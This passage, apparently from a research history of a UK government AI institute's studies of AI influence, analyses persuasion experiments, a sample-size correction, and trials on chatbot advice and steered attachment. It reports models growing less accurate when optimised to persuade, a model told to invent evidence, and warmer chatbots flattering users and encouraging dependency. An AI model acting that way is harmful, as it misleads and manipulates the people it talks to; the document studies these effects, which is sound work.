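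Choosing the most persuasive draft cost the Llama models 2.22 percentage points of accuracy. Training by imitation made them more accurate, by 4.89 points, but no more persuasive. For the strongest combinations of model, strategy and training, the team estimated an average effect of 15.9pp, compared with 9.4pp for all conversations, and 26.1pp among people who had started out opposed. About 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. (The estimate comes from the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, and the team used separate data to make the predictions.)

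This does not mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. AISI suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. The team also tested deception directly by telling the large Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would help. It was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive than the same model told to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But its accuracy was only 2.51 percentage points lower, so the instruction barely changed how much it made up, and the test provides little evidence about how persuasive lies are.

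The accuracy scores should be read with some caution. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their average scores correlated well with the automated ones, at 0.84. But GPT-4o wrote all 198 messages, so the test did not cover Grok or Llama. GPT-4.5's score also varied between experiments, from 70 per cent in the second to 81 per cent in the third. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer, and the most important falls in accuracy come from such comparisons.

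### One month later

The team contacted participants from the first experiment again after a month. GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.80 to 3.17 percentage points for the first round of conversations, and from 8.99 to 3.75 for the second. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained, which is a lot for one nine-minute conversation.

The written message's effect lasted better than the conversation's. After a month it had fallen from 6.05 to 3.00pp, which left it almost level with the conversation's, according to the tables in the study's supplement. Hackenburg and colleagues present conversation as the stronger medium based on the results immediately afterwards, when talking to GPT-4o was 2.94pp more persuasive than reading its message. The groups were too small to rule out a remaining difference of about a point after a month. Even so, the advantage of conversation probably matters less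 for an election several weeks away than the headline result suggests.

### Why the samples were so large

A standard formula gives the number of people needed to compare two groups:

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size δ, which statisticians call 80 per cent power.

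The published standard errors allow an estimate of σ. For one comparison between personalised and generic conversations, the standard error was 0.20, with about 12,800 people in each group. Dividing 0.20 by √(2/12,800) gives 16. Other comparisons give values close to 15, so 15 is a reasonable round estimate. This estimate is well below the 25 in the earlier example because the team adjusted for people's initial opinions.

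With σ = 15 and δ = 1pp, each group needs about 3,500 people. The table applies the formula to effects the team found.

| Comparison | Difference (pp) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation v. written message | 2.94 | 410 |
| Choosing the best draft, Llama models | 2.32 | 660 |
| Fact-based v. plain instruction | 2.29 | 670 |
| Choosing the best draft, commercial models in the third experiment | 0.80 | 5,500 |
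| Personalised v. generic | 0.43 | 19,100 |

A well-funded university team could have detected any of the first three effects. The institute's resources mattered more for detecting the small ones. In the second experiment, choosing the best draft seemed to do nothing for commercial models (−0.08pp), but with about 2,000 people per group, the test could reliably detect only differences of 1.3pp or more. The third experiment had nearly 9,000 people per group and found a gain of 0.80pp. A team with fewer resources might have stopped after the second experiment and reported that the method failed.

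Testing many models and strategies also takes a lot of people. The study needed fewer because the computer assigned the model, the strategy and the personalisation separately, so one conversation could count towards all three comparisons. The team also used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to train the model that chose between drafts. A study designed only to measure the larger effects would have produced far less training data.

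### What the participants may have cost

Hackenburg and colleagues mention a fixed fee for taking part but not its amount, so the cost can only be estimated. If sessions in the first experiment, which included two conversations, took 25 minutes and later sessions took 15, the 76,977 responses would have taken about 24,000 hours. At £8 an hour, roughly the rate in the 2024 study of model size, participants would have received about £190,000. At £12 an hour, plus a third for Prolific's fees, the total would be close to £390,000.

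These figures rest on guesses about pay and duration, and they leave out the follow-up survey, salaries, computing and the fact-checking of nearly half a million claims. Even the lower figure would use almost all of a £200,000 grant from the institute's first round, though it would fit easily within the £1 million that DSIT expected to spend with Prolific under its January 2025 contract. That contract began as the first experiment was ending, so some of the money probably came from elsewhere.

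### Who did what

The paper's list of contributions has nine lines. The table sorts the people on each line by affiliation.

| Task | Institute only | Institute and Oxford | Universities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the study | – | Hackenburg, Summerfield | Tappin, Rand |
| Designing the experiments | – | Hackenburg, Summerfield | Tappin, Hewitt, Rand |
| Training models | Black | Hackenburg | Hewitt |
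| Hosting models | Saunders | – | Lin |
| Analysing data | – | Hackenburg | Tappin, Hewitt |
| Making figures | – | Hackenburg | Tappin |
| Project support | Fist | – | – |
| Writing the first draft | – | Hackenburg | Tappin |
| Reviewing and editing | – | Hackenburg, Summerfield | Tappin, Hewitt, Lin, Margetts, Rand |

Of the four people who conceived the study, two held posts at both the institute and Oxford, and two held only university posts. On paper, academics had at least an equal part in setting the questions, and no one employed only by the government was involved.

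That is evidence that officials did not hand the universities a finished design. Two of the three analysts were also outside government, so people at the LSE and Stanford must have worked with at least some of the data. The study's questions also follow naturally from the two PNAS papers and Rand's earlier chatbot experiment.

But a contributions list records only who worked on the study that was carried out. It doesn't show whether a manager refused someone's proposal for a different study, or whether the institute would have paid for the same team to study something else. The paper's term "conceptualization" could mean having the original idea or joining a few early meetings. Hackenburg, who appears on seven of the list's nine lines, was both an Oxford doctoral student and an institute researcher, and the list doesn't distinguish between the two roles. The study could have been an academic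 project, begun as part of a thesis, that the government adopted, or a government project that an Oxford student helped to carry out. The people involved may not have drawn this distinction themselves.

Unlike the 2024 preprint on model size, the *Science* paper doesn't list who obtained the funding and computing time. It also doesn't list who managed the data or supervised the project, although an employer's influence would be easiest to see in those roles.

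### Company models, state computing and funding

Using these models did not require the institute's special relationships with AI companies. Of the 17 models in the comparison of sizes, 12 were versions of Qwen and Llama that anyone can download, and the other five were OpenAI and xAI models that any developer could pay to use through a public interface. The remaining two of the 19 models were presumably the Llama models after they had been trained by imitation to be persuasive. The system that chose between drafts was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service.

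The team also relied on public guesses about the size of the commercial models. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied an outside estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders had written online. Their main table and supplement give figures for GPT-4o that differ by a factor of four. By their estimate of the effect of size, a fourfold error would change predicted persuasion by about 1 percentage point. OpenAI could have provided the correct figures in one email. Either nobody at the institute asked, the company declined, or it answered under conditions that ruled out publication.

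Public computing mattered more. The team acknowledged using Isambard-AI but did not list which jobs ran there. The largest Llama model is the obvious candidate, because its 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, far more than a single processor can hold, and it had to answer participants while they waited. It took part in about 21,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of the total. The ten models with identical conversational training covered about a 5,000-fold range in computation, which would have been about 900-fold without the largest Llama. The finding on persuasion training depended on that model much less, because the small Llama model gained more from choosing between drafts (3.04pp) than the large one (2.12pp).

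In the July 2025 preprint of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged the Leverhulme Trust for supporting Tappin, and Isambard-AI, which they noted is funded by DSIT. They did not name DSIT as a funder of the study itself. They named it as one in the manuscript that *Science* accepted, in a separate funding statement after the references.

Journals usually require such a statement and preprint servers often don't, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tried to hide the department's role. Five authors listed the institute as an affiliation on the preprint's first page, but readers in July, when the study first became public, had to infer that the government had probably paid for it. Neither version gives an amount or identifies which costs DSIT covered.

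## Publication in Science and the correction of the sample size, December 2025 to June 2026

*Science* published the paper on 4 December 2025, seven months after the study's last conversations. AISI, the Oxford Internet Institute and the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), announced it the same day. The LSE followed on 9 December and the University of Oxford's main news site on 11 December. *Nature* published a study of chatbots and elections with some of the same authors at the same hour as the *Science* paper, so many commentators discussed the two together.

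### How the announcements shared out the credit

Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, the summary that AAAS released to journalists, credited "Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues" and did not mention any government. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* repeated the phrase "joint study" from the Oxford Internet Institute's release. Press coverage simplified the attribution further. Milmo's *AI sways political opinions using false facts* (2025), in the *Guardian*, attributed the findings to the British government's AI security body. Greenberg's *AI Accuracy Drops When It Gets More Persuasive*, on the technology site Digit, also presented the work as that body's.

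| Source | Whose study | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI's, with university colleagues | Over 76,000 participants |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, for the Oxford Internet Institute | Joint, Oxford and AISI | 76,977 UK adults |
| Beckwith, for AAAS | Hackenburg and colleagues | Nearly 77,000 participants |
| LSE | "Academics" at six institutions | Almost 77,000 people |
| University of Oxford | Joint, Oxford and AISI | Nearly 77,000 UK participants |
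| Milmo, in the *Guardian* | The government's AI security body | Nearly 80,000 British participants |

The study looked like government research in the *Guardian* and ordinary academic work in the AAAS summary. In the five institutional announcements, only the Oxford Internet Institute disclosed that DSIT had funded the study. Oxford and LSE used almost the same quotation from Helen Margetts, whom Oxford described as an Oxford professor and LSE described as its own visiting professor and senior adviser.

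Every figure in the last column is wrong because it is a count of responses, not people. The Oxford Internet Institute's release contains another mistake that matters more for judging the results. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote that professional fact-checkers had evaluated nearly half a million claims, but GPT-4o evaluated the claims and the professionals checked only a small sample. The release also lists training by imitation among the techniques that can raise persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, although that method produced no detectable gain. Both points are correct in the paper, so peer review could not have prevented either mistake.

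### Outside reactions

*Science* ran the paper with a Perspective, a short commentary, by Lisa Argyle, an outside specialist whose own experiment had found no clear advantage for customised or interactive messages. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, summarised the commentary in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, a collection of expert reactions for journalists. According to him, Argyle stressed that chatbots persuade by producing a dense stream of information, whether or not it is true, and are not "superhuman persuaders" in a psychological sense.

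Quattrociocchi called both papers methodologically strong but thought the effects they reported were probably underestimates, because people outside an experiment meet AI continually, often in search engines and office software they already trust. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo, writing for the same collection, was more cautious about applying the results to a campaign, because the British participants were paid, had consented to an experiment and lived in one country.

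The disagreement is about whether people would choose to have these conversations. If they would, repeated exposure might have a larger effect than the study measured. AISI said this was unclear, since the strongest effects came from long exchanges full of information. At the follow-up a month later, well over half the effect of one conversation had gone, so repeated conversations would have to add to the effect faster than it faded. Nobody has measured that here. Bailey and Torres (2025) nevertheless described the changes in voters' attitudes as "measurable and durable" in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

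Quattrociocchi also claimed that the quantity of arguments, not their quality, persuaded participants. The data do not establish this, because the researchers never randomised the number of claims or measured argument quality separately.

Neither professor mentioned that a government body had co-written the study, although some readers distrust state-sponsored persuasion research. Gayo Avello praised the study's scale, citing "almost 77,000" participants. He took that number from the main text, even though he had examined the study closely enough to list its limitations.

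### The correction of 4 February 2026

*Science* corrected the paper exactly two months after publication. The main text had reported 76,977 participants, but that was the number of responses. They came from 42,357 people, who gave an average of 1.8 each. The supplement had already distinguished responses from people. The journal said the correction did not affect the conclusions.

The mistake dates from at least July 2025, when Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in the preprint that "76,977 participants engaged in conversation" with a model. The sentence remained in the manuscript that *Science* accepted. That manuscript's abstract gave the sample as "N=76,977", which could refer to people or observations. The abstract in the published record of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) has "N = 76,977 participants",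 which is false. Somebody, perhaps a copy-editor relying on the main text, had changed the wording.

The journal's judgement about the conclusions looks right. If the repeat responses added no information, the study would have only 42,357 independent observations. A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, so the correct intervals would be about √(76,977/42,357), or 1.35, times as wide as the published ones. Both of the following intervals would still exclude zero: roughly 0.15 to 0.71, instead of 0.22 to 0.64, for the 0.43pp effect of personalisation, and about 1.7 to 2.9 for the 2.29pp advantage of telling a model to use facts.

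The real loss of precision is almost certainly smaller, because a person who returns to argue about a different issue with a different model supplies new information, particularly if the computer assigned the treatment separately each time. The researchers may also have accounted for repeat participation when they calculated the intervals, in which case they don't need widening.

Repeat participation matters more for who the results apply to. Someone who returned for a later experiment had probably read an earlier debrief and knew that the researchers were worried about AI persuasion. They might argue harder, or be used to the procedure and give in sooner. Random assignment keeps this from biasing a comparison between two chatbots, but the average effect may still not apply to people talking to a persuasive chatbot for the first time.

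Even after the correction, the study had 42,357 participants, more than the 25,982 in the 2024 experiment on model size. The paper's claim to be the largest investigation of AI persuasion at the time may well still be true.

### Pages that kept the old figure

The journal corrected its record, but other web pages about the study kept the old number. AISI's launch post still referred to "over 76,000 participants" in May 2026, and the University of Oxford still had "nearly 77,000 UK participants" in July. The LSE, Oxford Internet Institute and AAAS pages also carry the old number, with no note about the change. AISI's separate page for the paper reproduces the preprint abstract by Hackenburg and colleagues, which gives only "N=76,977", so a visitor cannot tell whether the figure refers to people or responses.

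Each of these organisations could fix the problem by editing one line, though press offices seldom revise old releases and this one is unlikely to harm anyone. In September 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost (2026) introduced a program to automate part of this work. It checks the site's archive every day against two databases of retractions and other notices, and alerts readers when a journal has retracted or flagged a study. A government body that publishes evidence for policymakers could presumably do the same for its much smaller archive.

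The correction also casts some doubt on Gausen's count of nearly 100,000 participants for the Human Influence team. If that total includes all 76,977 responses from this study, it is closer to a count of responses, and the team had reached at most about 65,000 different people, or fewer if anyone also took part in its other studies.

### The warning on the 2024 conspiracy study

On 11 June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about a different AI paper. Journals use such notices to warn readers of a possible problem while they investigate, and the investigation may lead to a correction, a retraction or neither.

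The paper reported a chatbot experiment that David Rand ran with Thomas Costello and Gordon Pennycook, and it was published in September 2024. The institute had no part in it. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against it over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect persisted two months later. AAAS had awarded the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the three researchers were due to accept at its annual meeting in February 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. The meeting opened eight days after the joint study was corrected. Four months later, AAAS's journal put a warning on the paper.

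Phelan described two problems in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the text that AAAS released. The authors had applied their rules for screening out participants differently in the manuscript and in the published analysis. The public dataset also contained extra rows added by a mistake in merging code. The problems came to light because some values in the paper were hard to reproduce from the public data. Phelan did not name whoever alerted the authors.

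The authors informed *Science* in May and supplied a corrected analysis, reporting that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch, for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that no finding or conclusion would change. He has an interest in saying so, but Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said that he and his students had independently reproduced the results in two experiments. New experiments are better evidence of whether such chatbots work than a second analysis of the old data, because a fault in the original dataset cannot affect them.

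Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since published the corrected data in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), an archive updated on 29 September 2026. After screening, it lists 748 records from the first study and 1,346 from the second, or 2,094 in all. The main analyses use the 2,044 records with complete answers from before and after the conversation. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, had reported 2,190 participants when the paper came out, so the sample has shrunk by between 4 and 7 per cent, depending on which corrected figure is the right comparison. The estimated effect is still about 20 per cent. The researchers have also prepared a ledger of every correction and a replacement supplement. *Science* does not appear to have announced the result of its evaluation.

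The paper's merging error came to light because the data had been online since August 2024. If the team had shared less, probably no one would have reported it. If the error had occurred in the joint study's unpublished conversation logs, for example by duplicating several hundred conversations before GPT-4o extracted the claims, an outsider would have had great difficulty finding it.

At the start of the conspiracy study, participants read on an MIT consent screen that the researchers might put their data in online repositories after removing identifying details, but the corrected archive omits free text. A second, fuller archive holds the survey files and code that outsiders need to repeat the whole analysis.

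### What reviewers could have caught

Peer review missed the errors in both papers, for different reasons. Nyhan proposes that journals rerun authors' data and code before accepting a paper. That would probably have exposed the conspiracy study's problems, since some of its published values could not be reproduced from the published files. It would not have caught the joint study's error, because the code could have produced the correct figure, 76,977, and the paper would still have mislabeled what it counted. To catch that, someone had to compare the main text with a long supplement, or count the distinct participant codes and ask why there were so few.

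The joint study changed in some useful ways between preprint and acceptance. The later version drops the phrase "Contrary to popular concerns" from the abstract, adds a glossary, and includes a baseline beside the main effects, so readers can see that the 2.32pp gain from choosing the best draft came on top of 7.3pp. Reviewers and editors often request changes like these, although the authors may have made them unprompted.

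Reviewers cannot check some other facts. They have to rely on the team's account of how it recruited people, and OpenAI would not have told them how its two versions of GPT-4o differed.

### Who pays for a mistake

*Science* named the conspiracy study's three authors in a warning notice that anyone who looks up the paper will find. Costello, the lead author, had to answer reporters while the journal was still checking the new results. The three authors also did the repair work, which covers dozens of data files.

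Errors in published papers also hurt journals. In a newspaper article about a different case, *We're retracting two papers from Stanford's outgoing president* (Thorp, 2023), Holden Thorp, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, called journals an obvious target for criticism and admitted that they are "often timid about explaining the details of errors". The June notice was good by that standard. It described the spliced rows in plain language before the journal had reached a verdict, which was somewhat damaging for a publisher that had just given the paper a prize.

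The February correction seems to have done AISI little damage. The error was harmless, and the news coverage had ended weeks before. The ten authors are formally responsible for the correction, and the two corresponding authors, Hackenburg and Ben Tappin, gave university email addresses in the paper. AISI had called the study its own at the launch, yet it left the old sample size on its website for at least three months after the journal changed it.

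The blame for a more serious error would have been divided differently. If the automated fact-checker had been badly wrong, persuasive chatbots might have been no less accurate than others. Newspapers that had credited the finding to the government's AI security body could then have reported that a government body had misled the public, and few would have distinguished the LSE's responsibility from the institute's. The institute would also have owed an explanation to the companies whose models it had described as inaccurate. When a paper has co-authors inside and outside government, neither side can control how much an error harms the other's reputation.

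Rand is a senior author of both papers, which links an institute project to a warning about work the institute had no part in. There is little evidence that the two notices form a pattern, since Rand did not analyse the joint study's data. But a government that relies on the reputations of well-known academics also takes on the risks of their other work.

Ministers are the furthest from the data and the least likely to notice a mistake. A minister who had told Parliament in January that the institute had tested AI persuasion on 77,000 people would have been repeating a figure from the government's own website. The Ministerial Code requires ministers to correct inadvertent errors to Parliament at the earliest opportunity, but somebody has to tell them about the error first, and they would have had no reason to suspect one from reading the institute's page.

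## Studies of political knowledge, personal advice and attachment, 2025 and 2026

The persuasion experiments measured how much a chatbot can change people's minds when instructed to. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as looking up facts, getting advice or finding companionship. The institute's Human Influence team released a paper on each of these uses between September and December 2025. Only the companionship paper is a joint study, since the other two list no university affiliations.

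### Looking up political facts

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who research politics with a chatbot end up worse informed than people who use a search engine. The preprint appeared in September 2025, and PNAS Nexus published the paper in 2026.

The study began with a survey of 2,499 British adults around the general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32 per cent had asked one for information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. The abstract gives the period as the week before the election, but the survey questions covered the previous four weeks, so the 13 per cent is better read as a monthly figure.

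The team then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people from Prolific. Participants rated 16 statements, half true and half false, on a seven-point scale. The statements covered immigration, climate change, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person researched two of these topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), then rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. The result held in further trials in which the team told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the person already believed.

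A finding of no difference is convincing only if the study could have detected one. Luettgau and colleagues did not formally calculate the sample size they needed and instead based it on similar studies. They did specify how small a difference would count as none, which makes their finding more convincing than a lack of statistical significance alone.

A bigger limitation is that the test covered only 16 statements. If a chatbot invented a figure about prison overcrowding, the test would miss it unless one of the eight false statements covered the same point. This may be why the result is compatible with the persuasion study, in which models told to concentrate on facts got more of them wrong. In a preprint by another team, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, participants in India and elsewhere said they had learned more from GPT-4o than from Google News but were worse at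 spotting misinformation. The preprint tested news retrieval, so it doesn't directly contradict the British result.

Six of the paper's nine authors are listed as institute staff on the team's other papers. The other three came from the government's AI Policy Directorate, the Collective Intelligence Project (a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI) and Anthropic. Anthropic makes Claude, one of the chatbots in the trials, and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that chatbots inform voters as well as a search engine does. All three companies' models produced similar results, so there is no sign that the connection favoured Claude, but a professor with no stake in the product would have been a more reassuring co-author.

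The trials also had a different kind of ethics review from the persuasion work. A Civil Service committee approved them under reference number 00001, which suggests this was its first case. The paper includes the full questionnaire and lists the test statements in its supplement, so another team could repeat the study with little help.

### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 2,302 people from a representative British sample talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The team varied how strongly the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether it gave specific actions or general advice, and whether it knew the person's details. About 95 per cent of participants answered a second survey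 two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6 per cent of participants who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Nobody checked what participants in either group had done. The gap of 16 percentage points is a better measure of the influence of personal advice than the headline 75 per cent, because the control group's answers show how readily people say yes to this question after any chat.

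Giving the chatbot personal details raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent reported following the advice.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed a hobby (a difference of 0.09, interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Between 6 and 8 per cent of each group got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between groups.

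The paper's title says that advice from AI does not improve well-being, but the study's design cannot establish this because everyone in it talked to a chatbot. The study shows that discussing a problem did no more good than discussing a hobby, but not whether either conversation was better or worse than none. According to the abstract, advice temporarily reduced well-being, while according to the discussion section, the conversations temporarily boosted it. Both are probably right, since people who discussed a problem could feel better than before and still have gained less than the hobby group.

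The safety precautions were elaborate for a 20-minute chat. Working with Pareto AI, the team recruited licensed clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to judge examples of good and bad advice. It used their judgements to train a small model that checked every message before the participant saw it. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply, according to the team's later manual review. The low rate is encouraging for ordinary use of GPT-4o, but the sample included few people in crisis, who are the subject of most public concern.

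Nine of the ten authors listed the institute as an employer. The tenth author and one of those nine listed Limbic AI, a London company that makes chatbots for mental-health services. Such a company may benefit from evidence that a general-purpose chatbot doesn't improve well-being, because it sells a specialised alternative.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The study of attachment was the most ambitious of the three. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about its own life, and at the other it was cold and formal.

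They could have done this by instructing the model to be friendly, but a user can undo such an instruction by asking for a different tone. They used a steering vector instead, which is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations. If h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer and v is the vector, the model continues from

h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the dose. The team trained v on about 16,000 pairs of replies, so that adding it made a relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made a relationship-avoiding reply more likely. In the trial λ took five values from −1 to 1. When simulated users asked for a different style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

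On Prolific, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a version of Llama every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed until the final session. Another 1,506 people had one conversation, and about 87 per cent of them answered a survey a month later. Each person was also assigned by computer to discuss either emotional matters or government policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions in the four-week trial.

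| Outcome, on a 0 to 100 scale | Difference (pp) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable it was | 5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| How helpful it was | 0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |

The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people who used them were 6pp sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5. The team estimates that the typical model companies released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and that the trend was upwards.

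None of this measurably changed people's emotional health. The estimated difference was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have detected quite a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters for a month were very slightly worse off (0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which they call a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. That label is rather strong for what they measured. The main classification depends only on the direction of each trend, however slight, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access.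 Warmer versions also agreed with users more, so sycophancy may account for some of the effect.

The paper qualifies the comparison with addiction by noting that a very high dose put people off, which is unlike most drugs. A published summary of the talk by Gausen, dated the same day as the preprint, referred less cautiously to "addiction-like patterns".

### Goodbyes and a survey of the public

The AI Security Institute's review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (7 December 2026) describes a four-week trial with about 2,000 British adults. At the end, 44 per cent of daily users chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, compared with 28 per cent of people who had talked to it once.

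This is almost certainly the same study. Kirk and colleagues report the 44 per cent and say that the odds of a goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one conversation. A probability of 44 per cent is equivalent to odds of 0.79 (0.44/0.56). Dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of 28 per cent, after one conversation.

Saying goodbye took participants time and earned them nothing extra, so it is a better measure of attachment than a questionnaire. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation. People who agree to 20 sessions with a chatbot and complete them may already be more likely to say goodbye. The researchers did randomly assign people to warm or cold chatbots, but found no significant difference in goodbyes on average, partly because the coldest version also prompted many of them.

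The trial's sign-up questionnaire also became a news story. Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals* attributes the finding to a representative survey of 2,028 people by the government's AI security body. The sample size and percentages match the questionnaire that Kirk and colleagues gave participants before the trial, in which 33 per cent had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year and 4 per cent did so daily. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but it consisted of paid volunteers who had signed up for a month of conversations with a chatbot and were probably more interested in chatbots than the general public is.

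### More institute staff and fewer professors

The institute supplied a larger share of the authors than it had for the persuasion study.

| Study | Authors | With an institute post | University post but no institute post | Neither | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | *Science* |
| Political knowledge | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 | PNAS Nexus |
| Personal advice | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | Preprint |
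| Attachment | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Preprint |

The two outsiders on the attachment paper, Bertie Vidgen and Scott Hale, had close ties to the team. Both had Oxford affiliations. Vidgen also held a post at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and Hale held one at the non-profit Meedan. Nobody from the LSE, Stanford or MIT took part in any of the three studies.

Affiliations also changed from paper to paper. The November advice paper lists Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield only as institute staff. The attachment preprint, which Kirk and colleagues posted on 1 December, also lists both at Oxford and gives a university contact address for Kirk. A reader who judged the papers' independence by their first pages would conclude that Oxford took part in only one study, even though Kirk and Summerfield worked on both.

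The attachment study nonetheless seems to have had the most academic origins of the three. Kirk, Summerfield, Vidgen and Hale conceived and designed it. In May 2025 the same four, with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, published an essay arguing that AI systems should take account of the relationships people form with them. The study's experiments had started on 4 April, a month before techUK publicised the institute's research agenda, so the agenda's proposal to study relationship-seeking AI seems to have described work already in progress.

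Kirk trained the models, built the website, managed the data collection and did the analysis. Staff with posts only at the institute hosted the model, supported the project and helped plan the analysis. Anybody can download the model, and training the vector took only eight high-end processors, so the institute's early access to companies' models played no part. Money probably mattered more than that access. Participants earned £12 an hour, so if each daily session took 15 minutes including questionnaires, the 37,556 sessions would have cost about £113,000 before bonuses and Prolific's fees.

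The preprint has no funding statement. In May 2025, while the trial was running, DSIT raised the value of its Prolific contract to keep existing studies going. The trial may have been one of those studies.

Oxford's involvement added a second ethics review, by the Oxford Internet Institute's committee, to the government institute's own. Kirk and colleagues also preregistered the trial and state that all their data and code are on GitHub. They don't specify whether "all" includes what people wrote to the chatbot. Half the participants were discussing their emotional lives, which would be a good reason to leave those messages out, and by 2026 the government institute had a rule against sharing transcripts.

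### Whether reassuring results came out as readily

The government made the AI Security Institute's long-term budget conditional on a continuing need for its work, which gives the institute a motive to prefer alarming results. The knowledge study is the best evidence that it also published reassuring ones. On 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after the preprint, the institute wrote in a public post, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It also listed the study's limits and added that its other research showed models becoming more persuasive.

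In April 2026, the list of the team's blog posts on AISI's website included the persuasion and knowledge studies but apparently nothing on attachment. The attachment paper's findings could easily have made headlines, so the institute was not simply promoting whatever was most frightening.

However, good news about chatbots serves both the British government, which wants people to adopt AI, and Anthropic, which sells it. The advice study is a harder test because its main result on well-being suits almost nobody. Talking to a chatbot about a problem was neither better nor worse for well-being than talking about a hobby. The team published this result but put the discouraging half, that it was no better, in the title. "Advice from a chatbot does no measurable harm to well-being" would have described the same comparison. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* likewise told readers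 that the advice usually wouldn't improve their well-being.

The studies also differed in how quickly they were released. The persuasion preprint appeared about two months after the last conversation, and the attachment preprint about five months after the trial ended. The survey of voters took roughly 14 months to come out. The team may have held it back until the trials were ready, which would be an ordinary reason for delay, but evidence that one voter in eight had consulted a chatbot would have been useful sooner.

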